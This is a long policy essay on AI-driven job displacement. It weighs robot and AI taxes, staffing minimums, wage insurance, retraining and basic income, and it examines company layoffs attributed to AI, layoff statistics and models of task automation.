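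The best robot tax in this model is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the third. It falls to zero once the older routine workers retire. The tax is meant to help those workers because they chose their occupation before automation became cheap and can't change it. Young people still can, and permanent protection would weaken their reason to learn something else. Rebelo and colleagues add that a government would find it hard to end the tax on schedule, because it would keep being tempted to help the routine workers of the time. They also reject Bill Gates's argument that a robot tax should replace lost taxes on wages, since automation raises total tax revenue in their model.

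In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) make few assumptions about how production works and derive a robot tax from evidence on how robots change wages at each level of the income distribution. Their April 2022 draft put the tax between 3.78 and 6.42 percent. The published range is 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, as Dizikes (2022) reports in *Should we tax robots?* The tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then does less to widen inequality. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

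A 5 percent tax on an AI system that costs $18,000 a year would be $900, far less than the $16,800 in the layoff trap. In the five-firm example, a $900 tax would reduce automation by one or two loads out of 100. The robot taxes are small because they correct only what income taxes can't, and because the measured effects of industrial robots on wages are small. The $16,800 figure comes from chosen parameters, not from data. The evidence so far supports a modest tax, which would save few jobs.

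AI could change the timing. Rebelo and colleagues let the tax expire because young people can move into non-routine work, but AI now reaches much of that work. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find that a government should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones. That may happen once AI can replace people in enough cognitive tasks, so in their analysis the tax would start late rather than end early.

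### What a tax collector could measure

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* cites sceptics who consider automation taxes hard to define, administer and justify. The difficulty is clear when an insurer that dismissed 97 handlers competes with a new one that opened with three supervisors and an AI system. The first firm's payroll records show the dismissals, but the second has never employed a handler. To tax both equally, an official would have to estimate how many people the new firm would have hired without AI. Falk and Tsoukalas think that payroll and procurement records would allow an approximate answer, and that even an imprecise tax would help.

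The alternative is to tax something easier to count, such as tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads or writes (unrelated to "token roles"). *Position* (2026) rates a tax on tokens high for auditability and a levy on automation low. But a token tax is easy to audit because it doesn't measure displacement, so it falls equally on a system that replaces a claims handler and on one that helps her investigate a difficult claim.

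Governments have tried or considered only a few measures, and these are narrow. Beraja and Zorzi list a cut in South Korea's tax credits for investment in automation, an excise tax on autonomous vehicles in Nevada and a proposal in Geneva to tax automated cashiers. They also note that US taxes favour automation. Removing such an advantage is easier to defend than a new tax, because it doesn't require knowing the size of an externality.

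### Steering AI towards better tools

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, are more concerned with what kind of AI companies build than with how fast firms adopt it. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. A tool that only speeds up existing work may not qualify, because higher output can lower the price of that work and therefore workers' pay.

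Acemoglu and colleagues use three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics to illustrate how technologies affect workers differently. The first guides an untrained person step by step, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do the repair, and mechanics' pay falls even if airlines hire more of them. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but also lets juniors compete for work that only experienced mechanics used to do. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, where demand is growing and almost nobody yet has the skills. Acemoglu and colleagues regard only this third kind of technology, which creates new tasks, as unambiguously good for workers. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

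They argue that companies build too little of it because they expect higher returns from automation, because past investment steers later research, and because many AI developers regard replacing human abilities as the field's highest goal. Their nine policy directions include public investment in AI for health care and education, a tax code that favours machines less, and a stronger voice for workers. They also propose intellectual property protection for workers' expertise, which would address the worry that employees' own records train their replacements, and looser occupational licensing, which would help people enter protected jobs but expose current workers in those jobs to more competition.

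Their optimism depends partly on AI being unreliable. They argue that an automated system must be nearly flawless before a firm can leave it unsupervised, while an assistant is useful even if it sometimes errs. This argument weakens as systems improve. New tasks help workers only while people do them better or more cheaply than AI. And an agency that funds pro-worker tools must predict how employers will use them, which is hard because the same diagnostic assistant could make a mechanic more skilled at one airline and easier to replace at another.

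### A staffing minimum in place of a tax

In the five-firm example, a rule that people must do at least 65 of every 100 loads would stop automation at 35, the same level as the tax. But the regulator would need to know much more to write that rule. The right tax depends on the sales lost from each automated load and on the number of firms. The right minimum depends on those two things and also on how much AI saves and how hard the work is to convert, which vary by sector and which firms know better than officials do.

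A minimum headcount would also go out of date as the price of AI changed. If that price fell from $18,000 to $6,000 per load, the joint optimum would rise from 35 automated loads to 55. Firms paying the same $16,800 tax would make that change without a new rule, but a minimum of 65 people would keep 20 too many at each firm until someone changed it. A union might reasonably prefer the minimum because it fixes the number of jobs however cheap AI becomes. The minimum is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can count employees without deciding what counts as automation.

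The equivalence holds only if the 65 people do the work. An insurer that has to pay them anyway has a reason to use them while AI costs $18,000 per load. If AI cost $500, or handled claims faster and more accurately, the insurer might use it for all 100 loads and have its employees just sign off on the results. Their wages would still support other firms' sales, as the layoff trap requires, but a benefit payment of the same size would also do that and leave them free to do something useful.

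The models of Beraja and Zorzi and of Rebelo and colleagues support only temporary protection, for workers who had no chance to prepare. A permanent minimum goes further. The bus workers' contracts that forbid layoffs over new technology come closer to the protection these models support, provided the employer may leave a post empty when its holder retires.

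## The case for letting firms automate and protecting incomes instead

Supporters of the third position would let the insurer automate all 100 workloads and then ask what happens to the 97 handlers. They hold this view for different reasons, and some would reject one another's arguments.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank whose president opposes union limits on AI, makes the bluntest version of this case in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*, a reply to Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's proposal for pro-worker AI. ITIF argues that if fewer electricians can install the same amount of cable, the others can do different work and the country produces more in total. A policy that favoured only technologies that left no one worse off would have counted against the tractor. ITIF adds that many threatened jobs are dull or painful, and it lists processing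 insurance policies among jobs with low satisfaction. It accepts that dismissal hurts workers and calls for better training and adjustment aid.

ITIF cites a US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey as evidence that displaced workers move to new jobs. About 66 percent of people displaced from jobs they had held for at least three years had found work again, and most of those in new full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. At that rate, 64 of the insurer's 97 handlers would be working and 33 would not, though some of the 33 might have chosen to retire. But the survey describes ordinary layoffs, in which one employer shrinks while others hire, so it is a poor guide to a technology that could shrink many office occupations at once.

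Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a milder case in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026). He told a US Senate committee that fears about AI and jobs go beyond the current evidence, and he asked Congress for better data and for plans that cover several possible futures. This is an argument for waiting, and someone who expects large job losses could accept it for now.

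### Why workers might want better machines

The economist Benjamin Jones argues in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that workers should hope AI beats them by a wide margin at whatever it takes over. Suppose a small home repair requires an hour of claims handling and an hour of roofing, and that handlers and roofers both earn $30 an hour. The repair costs $60, so an hour's pay buys half of one. A machine then takes over the handling, and competition passes the saving on to customers:

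| Who handles the claim | Price of a repair | Repairs that an hour's pay buys | Workers' share of the price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person, for $30 | $60 | 0.50 | 100% |
| A machine, for $27 | $57 | 0.53 | 53% |
| A machine, for $1 | $31 | 0.97 | 97% |

The $27 machine, a "so-so" technology, takes nearly half of what customers spend and barely lowers the price. With the $1 machine, handling is almost free and nearly all the money goes to roofers, because no machine can do their part of the job. Jones calls such work a bottleneck. The displaced handlers also gain if they can become roofers at the same pay.

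Their arrival might push roofers' wages down, but the good machine leaves far more room for that. If the wage is *w* and the machine costs *c* per repair, an hour's pay buys

*w*/(*w* + *c*)

repairs, which is more than the original half whenever *w* is greater than *c*. With the $27 machine, roofers are worse off once their pay falls below $27. With the $1 machine, their pay would have to fall below $1. The $27 machine also shows how workers can gain while their share of income falls, a possibility that Autor and Kausik explore in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026).

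Jones's main historical example is farming, which employed 80 to 90 percent of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2 percent today. Real income per worker is about 25 times higher, and labour still receives about two thirds of national income. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs about $4, because transport, processing and shop work still need many people.

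Jones accepts that the argument fails if AI is only slightly better than people, or if jobs disappear too fast for workers to find other work. If the handlers can't become roofers, the roofers can buy almost twice as many repairs as before and the handlers can buy none. The argument also fails if machines can do everything, which Jones thinks is far off, because no bottleneck is left and the owners of the machines receive nearly all the income.

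The mechanism also depends on competition among AI suppliers. A supplier that could handle a claim for $1 but had no rivals might charge $27 and keep the other $26, leaving workers no better off than with the mediocre machine. Falk and Tsoukalas argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) that more productive AI makes excessive automation worse, because each firm also hopes to take customers from its rivals, but they don't claim that better AI makes society worse off overall.

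### When a required person makes the result worse

In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a professor of employment law, objects to human review rules for a different reason. Lobel observes that legislators insist most strongly on a person where the stakes are highest, often without asking whether the person does better than the machine. Lobel would compare the two on accuracy, safety, how many people each can serve, how well others can explain and trace its errors, how fast it improves and who is liable. Where the machine is better, Lobel argues, the law should encourage firms and agencies to automate, sometimes require them to, and in some circumstances forbid people to intervene.

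A rule can take a decision away from people without eliminating their jobs. Aviation already has such a rule. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying, but the pilots stay on board.

The effect of a human review rule depends on what it lets the reviewer do. In the earlier example, where software misses 10 of every 100 patients who are getting worse and a nurse misses 20, only 2 are missed if either can raise the alarm. If the hospital acts on the software's warning only after the nurse agrees, it misses 28, more than either would miss alone, though it also acts on fewer false alarms. Lobel's argument is therefore strong against a rule that lets people veto a better system's warnings, but weak against one that lets them add their own.

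Lobel also wants legislators to stop treating job protection as a question of safety. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill to require human safety operators in self-driving trucks. Supporters defended it both as a safety measure and as protection for the state's 60,000 truckers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and he vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel agrees with the first veto and would deal with the job losses separately, through retraining, taxes and social welfare. Separating the two issues is sensible, but it helps truckers only if the legislature then addresses their losses. The safety case for removing the operators is also incomplete. Lobel cites a federal estimate that human error accounts for 94 percent of serious crashes, but that doesn't show how many crashes self-driving trucks would cause.

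### Employer power as the problem

Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer (2026), labour economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a pro-union think tank, share ITIF's doubts about AI-specific rules but agree with it on little else. They argue that technology mostly determines how fast an economy grows, while policies and institutions determine who gets the proceeds. In their view, employers already had too much power over pay before generative AI, which gives them another way to use it. They would remove barriers to forming unions, strengthen social insurance and keep unemployment low. Low unemployment helps because a claims handler with other job offers can refuse a worse contract, whatever software the insurer buys.

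They don't rule out intervention in AI itself. The institute's notes from their May 2026 discussion include a tax on tokens to slow AI use and, if job losses prove unprecedented, the redistribution of ownership. Their first remedy would also be difficult in practice, because unions would have to grow fastest in offices where they have hardly any members. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) puts union membership at just under 6 percent of US private-sector workers, and finds that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be unionised.

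### What compensation would cost

The idea that people who gain from an economic change can compensate those who lose is older than AI. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) traces it to the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who wrote in 1939 that a government could tax the people who gain from lower tariffs and compensate those who lose, so that nobody ended up worse off.

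The insurer could pay for this out of the $4.02 million it saves each year. If all 97 handlers found jobs at $44,400, making up the difference from their old pay would cost $1.51 million a year. If only 64 found such jobs and the other 33 received their full old salary, the cost would be $2.98 million. But if the AI system cost $55,000 per load, the saving would be only $320,000, too little to compensate them in either case. Jones's condition therefore matters here too, because the money for compensation has to come from what automation saves.

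### Wage insurance and severance pay

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference when a new job pays less than the old one. The United States offered it to workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid up to half the difference for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000 under the 2009 rules. A handler whose pay fell from $60,000 to $44,400 would receive $7,800 a year until the payments reached that limit.

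*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used records on 76,500 workers to compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, the age at which they became eligible for wage insurance. Disability benefit rules also change at 50, so the study subtracted the difference between the same age groups at firms that had been refused trade assistance. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. Over four years, it raised earnings by more than $18,000, not counting the subsidy, compared with average earnings of $68,630 for those just too young. Higher tax receipts and lower unemployment payments more than covered the cost.

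The gain came from returning to work sooner. Eligible workers were no more likely to move into growing industries, and the effect on employment disappeared after four years. The younger workers could still get training, so the study compares wage insurance with other help. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggested that the two may have similar long-run effects. Schemes in Canada and Germany produced weak or unclear results, perhaps because Canada's required a full-time job within 26 weeks and Germany's required an application before the job began.

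Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants federal wage insurance for older workers displaced by AI, and New York legislators introduced a state version in February 2026 (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the labor law*, 2026). But wage insurance gives nothing to someone who finds no job. Hyman and colleagues also caution that their estimate may not hold for a much larger programme, in which many more subsidised workers would compete for the same vacancies.

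Severance pay reaches people who find no work. The employer pays a lump sum at dismissal, when the worker most needs it, and nobody has to prove that AI was the cause. Half a year's pay for the 97 handlers would cost the insurer $2.91 million, which is less than it saves from automation in nine months. But a handler who starts a new job right away gets the same sum as one who never works again. People the insurer would have hired in later years get nothing, and an employer that goes bankrupt may not pay anyone.

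### Retraining and public jobs

Retraining is the most popular remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, reviews two large randomised evaluations of US programmes. The first, which ran from 1987 to 1992, found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings. In the second, intensive job counselling helped, but training did not raise earnings or employment within 30 months. Privately run programmes that train people for a particular industry have done much better, though Jacobs warns that they may not work as well elsewhere and may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them.

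Studies of training for workers displaced by trade disagree. Equitable Growth describes a 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department that put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant after four years, largely because participants earned less while they trained. The economist Benjamin Hyman later relied on the element of luck in who was approved for training, since some officials approved far more applications than others. He found that trained workers gave up about $10,000 in income during the course and earned $50,000 more over ten years. His method accounts better for differences between people who train and people who don't, and it allows time for the benefits to appear.

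Even good training helps only if there are jobs to fill afterward. A handler who spends two years learning bookkeeping may find that AI is already doing that work. Anthropic, an AI company with a commercial interest in adoption, accepts in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) that retraining and job matching may fail if AI can replace people across most of the economy.

Governments could create jobs for displaced workers. Senator Brian Schatz planned a tax on AI companies' revenues to pay for retraining with a living stipend, and subsidies for state and local governments that hire displaced workers (Axios, *Schatz plots AI jobs bills*, 2026). A House bill of August 2026 would tax large AI companies to fund a Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs to offset AI layoffs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026).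 The tax would fall on either tokens or revenue (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).

These are proposals, so they have no results to judge. They would help people whom wage insurance doesn't cover, but the agency would have to find useful work for them, or the government would be creating token roles itself. It would also have to set wages that don't simply draw people away from other employers.

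### Basic income and shares in AI profits

A basic income pays everyone a regular sum without conditions, so it reaches young people whom insurers never hired as well as the handlers they dismissed. But it's poorly targeted. In a town of 1,000 adults, paying each of them $12,000 a year costs $12 million whether AI has displaced five of them or 500, and each payment replaces only a fifth of a handler's salary. Trials can measure how recipients spend the money and how much they work, but not what a permanent national scheme would do to wages, prices and taxes. Not all supporters of automation support basic income. ITIF, for example, has published a piece titled *UBI: Unbelievably Bad Idea*.

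A public wealth fund would instead hold shares in companies that profit from AI and pay the returns to the public. Brookings lists such funds among current proposals, along with wider stock ownership. They suit cases where Jones's mechanism fails because a supplier has no rivals. If the supplier keeps $26 on each claim and the fund owns half the company, $13 can go to the public. If competition eliminates the profit, the fund pays little, but prices are lower. The fund must first acquire the shares, though, and a dismissed handler would be left with almost nothing if its stake were small or profits were poor that year.

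Brookings also objects that measures like these replace income without replacing the purpose and social connection people get from work. That is a reason to want good jobs, but a weak reason to preserve token ones.

### Promised and not paid

The most damaging objection to the third position is that governments have tried it before, with poor results. In 1962 the United States lowered barriers to trade and promised help to workers who lost their jobs as a result. Equitable Growth reports that officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in roughly the first six years. Later reforms helped many more people, but the Reagan administration cut the approval rate from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the two years that followed. Competition from China may have eliminated 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but between 2004 and 2006 the programme covered only about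 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Congress let the programme, which unions had long called "burial insurance", lapse in 2022.

Much of the trouble came from making workers prove why they had lost their jobs. AI would make the cause harder to prove, since an insurer can automate, lose customers and reorganise in the same year. Yet a New Jersey bill would give 26 extra weeks of unemployment benefit only to people displaced by AI, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for strengthening general unemployment insurance instead, so that people get help however they lost their jobs. That is the better design, but a larger budget would not be enough, because the US system was never meant for large, prolonged job losses,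 as Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains.

Congress has so far shown more interest in studying the problem than in funding a response. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills introduced in the year to March 2026 that explicitly addressed AI's effects on the labour market, with better data and training as their main priorities.

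Displaced workers may also be unable to insist on payment. The insurer's handlers can strike while it needs them, but once dismissed they no longer share a workplace, and many will have no union. Jones cites the English farm labourers of 1830 as a warning. They rioted after losing their winter work to threshing machines. The unrest added to the pressure for the Reform Act of 1832, but the act gave political power to the middle class rather than the labourers.

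Today's displaced workers can vote, so politicians have some reason to help them. Equitable Growth cites research in which voters punished the governing party more for job losses caused by foreign competition, especially where officials had denied more applications for help. Another study found that counties with more successful applications were less likely to ask for tariffs. A government that wants voters to accept automation has an interest in compensating displaced workers, though the same interest didn't save the programme for workers displaced by trade.

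Workers would be safer if the payments became law, with automatic eligibility and secure funding, before large layoffs began. A later legislature could still cut the payments. It could also repeal a staffing rule, but the workers it protects would still have their jobs, and often a union, to help them fight the repeal.

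## Are firms cutting down to small supervising staffs?

All three positions are based on the assumption that firms are moving towards something like the invented insurer, which has three people where it used to have 100. Several well-known companies have cut jobs since 2025 and attributed the cuts to AI. None of those described here has cut nearly as large a share of its staff as the insurer, and some have had to bring people back.

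### What companies announced and what changed

Block, the American payments company that owns Cash App and Square, made one of the largest cuts. In February 2026 it announced that it would dismiss about 4,000 people, going from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000 (Fortune, 2026). Jack Dorsey, its chief executive, said that AI tools and smaller, flatter teams made this possible. According to Fox Business' *Jack Dorsey cuts nearly half of Block workforce amid major AI overhaul*, he also said that Block was not in trouble and that a smaller workforce would give it "the space to grow our business the right way".

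The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI* attributes the cut to earlier overhiring and structural problems. Block had 5,477 employees in 2020 and 12,428 in 2022, according to the blog post *Block just mass-fired 4,000 people and called it progress*. The cut therefore returned the company to roughly the size it was in 2020, before today's AI tools existed. *Block Cuts 4,000 Jobs and Credits AI* reports that Block's former head of communications thought the cuts "read like standard prioritization and cost management".

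Block has done well since the layoffs. Dorsey said in August that it was shipping products faster with about half the staff, according to Adams's *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (2026). Its gross profit for the third quarter was 22 percent higher than a year earlier. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, takes the results as a sign that AI is doing the work of the dismissed staff. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the growth in operating income almost entirely to lending through Cash App, where new consumer loans rose 40 percent. Block's spending on product development, where AI coding tools should save the most, fell by only 11 percent. This may be because many of the people it dismissed did other work, or because the tools are expensive.

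Overhiring and AI could both have contributed to the cuts. A company with too many people can cut some of them without any new technology, and may cut more if it expects AI to help those who stay. To work out how many of the 4,000 jobs AI replaced, we would need to know how many people Block would have kept without it.

The link between AI and job cuts is clearer at Salesforce, which sells business software. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that the company had cut its customer support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000 because AI agents had taken over part of the work. Salesforce sells such agents to other companies, so Benioff had a reason to advertise the result. The remaining 5,000 were still more than half of the original support staff.

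Over several years, Ford handed quality checks on its vehicles to automated systems and let go of veteran engineers who used to do them. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how Ford put 350 experienced engineers, some of them former employees, back on quality work in June 2026. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had "mistakenly" thought that AI and its existing design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. In the same week, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality, for the first time in sixteen years. The ranking can't be evidence that the rehiring worked if the engineers only returned in June, because buyers had already rated their cars.

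In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs and said that an AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But Illingworth reports that the bank needed overtime to cope and had team leaders answering calls. The bank later withdrew the cuts and admitted that it had misjudged them.

Surveys suggest such reversals are fairly common. Illingworth cites a June 2026 survey by the recruitment company Robert Half, in which 32 percent of US hiring managers said they had rehired for a role they cut because of AI. In an April 2025 survey by Orgvue, 39 percent of business leaders had made people redundant because of AI, and 55 percent of those, or about a fifth of all the leaders, admitted to wrong decisions. But the Robert Half figure doesn't show what share of the cut jobs were refilled, because it would include a manager who cut 50 jobs and refilled one.

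### Reasons to blame AI and reasons not to mention it

A chief executive who has hired too many people has a reason to blame layoffs on AI, because that makes them look like part of a strategy instead of the correction of a mistake. *Block Cuts 4,000 Jobs and Credits AI* cites a finding by the consultancy Oxford Economics that many layoffs blamed on AI were corrections of overhiring during the pandemic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called this "AI washing". A firm may also truthfully cite AI before it has replaced anyone, because the firm expects software to do the work next year or needs the money to buy the software.

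Other firms prefer not to mention AI. Fox and Shorey described how Amazon avoided the word "automation" when it planned for a future with far fewer warehouse hires. Since 2025, New York has required employers to disclose on layoff notices whether the cuts are related to AI. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no notice cited AI in the first year. Either AI caused no large layoffs in New York, or employers did not report it. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts as related to AI.

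One way to judge such claims is by whether the firm names the work AI has taken over. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports similar advice to employers from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps dismissed employees find new jobs, and the labour-data company Lightcast. By this standard, Salesforce's claim about support work is stronger than Block's about tools and flatter teams. But a firm can name the work and still be wrong, as Commonwealth Bank was.

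### What the layoff counts measure

Challenger, Gray & Christmas also keeps the best-known count of US layoffs. It adds up the job cuts that employers announce and sorts them by the reason employers give, so its totals are open to the same doubts as those reasons. Giella reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, or 21 percent of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The firm has counted 214,218 AI-related cuts since it began tracking them separately in 2023, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. About two thirds of those came in 2026.

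Employers announced 692,510 job cuts of all kinds in the first eleven months of 2026, 41 percent fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). More than half of the drop came from government, which had made very large cuts in 2025. AI's share of all layoffs therefore rose partly because other layoffs fell.

AI's share of announced job cuts swings widely from month to month. According to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*, it was 25 percent in March, under 3 percent in October and 28 percent in November. Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Its home state of Ohio had 15,790 of that month's 75,321 cuts, so much of November's increase may come from this one company's plan, which will take about four years to carry out.

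Even the 2026 total of 142,393 cuts is less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million payroll jobs in the US.

By 2025, 95 percent of the firms that had invested in AI reported no measurable effect on profits and losses, according to a paper by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cited in Equitable Growth's *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market*. A firm that had replaced most of a department with cheap software would probably have noticed the effect on its profits. However, the finding predates the larger cuts of 2026.

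### Low unemployment and fewer first jobs

US unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026) and has been below 5 percent since September 2021 (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). This rules out mass displacement on the scale of a deep recession, but a small group could still be seriously harmed. Researchers worry most about people looking for their first office job.

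Equitable Growth calls the early evidence on jobs mixed. Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab found that employment of young workers had fallen meaningfully in the occupations most exposed to AI. Other researchers found that unemployment among recent graduates was rising before firms had language models. The Yale Budget Lab, using the government's monthly survey of households, found no sign that language models had reduced the need for cognitive work. Equitable Growth adds that tariffs, inflation and tighter immigration enforcement could explain much of the weakness in hiring.

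*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official records of each person's pay and hours. It found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects of more than 1 percent. But the surveys were from 2023 and 2024, when workers mostly used AI as an assistant, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of agents that carry out whole tasks.

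Entry-level hiring can fall sharply while the unemployment rate stays low. Suppose a labour force of 1,000 people includes 40 who are unemployed and 20 young people in office jobs exposed to AI. Employers then hire fewer beginners, and the number of young people in those jobs falls by a fifth, to 16. If two of the missing four take jobs in shops, one stays at university and one looks for work, the number of unemployed rises only from 40 to 41, and the rate from 4.0 to 4.1 percent.

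Layoff counts would not show this change. If ten of the insurer's 100 handlers leave each year and it replaces none of them, it will have 70 after three years without having dismissed anyone. The people it would have hired don't know they would have got the jobs, and they would receive neither severance pay nor wage insurance.

A fall in the unemployment rate does not necessarily mean that more people are working. In November the rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent even though employers cut 6,000 jobs. The two figures come from separate surveys, and the rate can also fall because people stop looking for work.

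### How many people oversee the machines

We can't work out a supervision ratio from layoff announcements, because they give the number of people who leave but not how much work the machines do or how many of the remaining staff oversee it.

IBM has an internal system, AskHR, for employees' questions about pay, leave and other personnel matters. Illingworth reports that, according to IBM, it answers 94 percent of them without passing them to a person. The other 6 percent are the difficult ones, so IBM needs more than 6 percent of the people who used to answer questions. If an ordinary question takes a person 5 minutes and a difficult one takes 30, a hundred questions would once have taken 650 minutes. The six difficult ones take 180, so people would still do 28 percent of the original work.

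That 28 percent also includes no supervision. The staff answer the difficult questions that the system could not, and they don't have to see the 94 answers it gave by itself. The 94 percent figure counts all the questions the system answered, including any it answered wrongly. An escalation rate like this therefore measures how much work is left for people, but not how closely anyone watches the rest.

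IBM has also said it will triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said the hiring was "for all these jobs that we're being told AI can do". Illingworth groups IBM's plan with the reversals at Ford and Commonwealth Bank, but it may not be a reversal, because the new hires may not be doing work that AskHR took over.

Other ratios require similar care. If a robotaxi company has one remote assistant on duty for every 40 cars, day and night, it employs about one assistant for every nine or ten cars, because filling each post takes 168 hours a week, or about four full-time employees. It will also employ cleaners and mechanics. Ratios of people to AI agents are harder to interpret, because an agent is not a fixed amount of work. A firm can split the same job among five agents or 50, and an engineer who starts ten coding agents in the morning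 may spend the rest of the day on something else. NEC's 70 or 80 agents could be doing the work of 200 people or of ten. Hours of human attention per 100 finished cases would be a better measure, and a rule on supervision would need something like it.

### When the remaining work becomes more valuable

The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb dispute the idea that a job shrinks in proportion to the tasks that software takes over. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study work in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others:

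*value* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ,

where each *q* is the quality of one task. The name comes from a rubber seal whose failure destroyed a space shuttle in 1986. A very good result on nine tasks is worth little if the tenth fails.

A worker in this model has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. For example, a claims handler might have an hour for each claim and three tasks: reading the papers, estimating the loss and explaining the decision. She gets a task right 90 percent of the time with 20 minutes, 97 percent with 30 minutes and 99 percent with the full hour. The claim is handled correctly only if all three tasks are done correctly.

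| Who does the three tasks | Claims handled correctly if the machine is right 80% of the time | Claims handled correctly if the machine is right 97% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handler does all three | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Machine does one, handler two | 75.3% | 91.3% |
| Machine does two, handler one | 63.4% | 93.1% |
| Machine does all three | 51.2% | 91.3% |

The 80 percent machine does its task worse than the handler did, but giving it one task improves the result because she then has 30 minutes for each of the others. Giving it a second task makes the result worse. The 97 percent machine makes her remaining work more valuable. If it does two tasks, each extra percentage point of quality in her own task adds 0.94 points to the final result, compared with 0.64 with the 80 percent machine. An index that rated her job as two thirds automated would not show any of this, and Gans and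 Goldfarb conclude that such indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way.

The same table shows how she could lose her job. Beside the 97 percent machine, she raises the share of claims handled correctly from 91.3 to 93.1 percent. An hour of her time costs about $30, so, ignoring the cost of the machine, she is worth keeping only if a mishandled claim costs the insurer more than about $1,600, up from $125 with the 80 percent machine. An insurer of cheap phones might therefore go straight from automating one task to all three when the better machine becomes available. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that firms may adopt automation in jumps even when the technology improves smoothly.

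The insurer can use the time that automation frees to give each handler more claims rather than more time per claim, and then it needs fewer handlers. Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that whether jobs survive depends largely on whether customers want more of the product when it becomes cheaper or better. A law firm that cuts its prices may find clients who used to go without a lawyer. Claims handling has much less room to grow, because the number of burst pipes doesn't rise when claims become cheaper to process.

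There is little direct evidence yet of how often work has this multiplying structure. The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains*, a newsletter from a company that sells workforce assessments, presents a calculation by Anthropic as confirmation. Anthropic estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth if tasks were separable, and 0.7 to 0.9 points if they were complements. But Anthropic got the lower estimate by assuming that tasks are complements, so the calculation can't show that they are.

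Even where the theory holds, higher pay for the remaining workers does not show that jobs are safe. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy close to full automation and finds that average pay per human job can hold up, or grow without limit, while the number of those jobs and total pay collapse. The insurer could raise its three supervisors' salaries from $60,000 to $90,000 and still pay 95.5 percent less in wages than when it employed 100 handlers.

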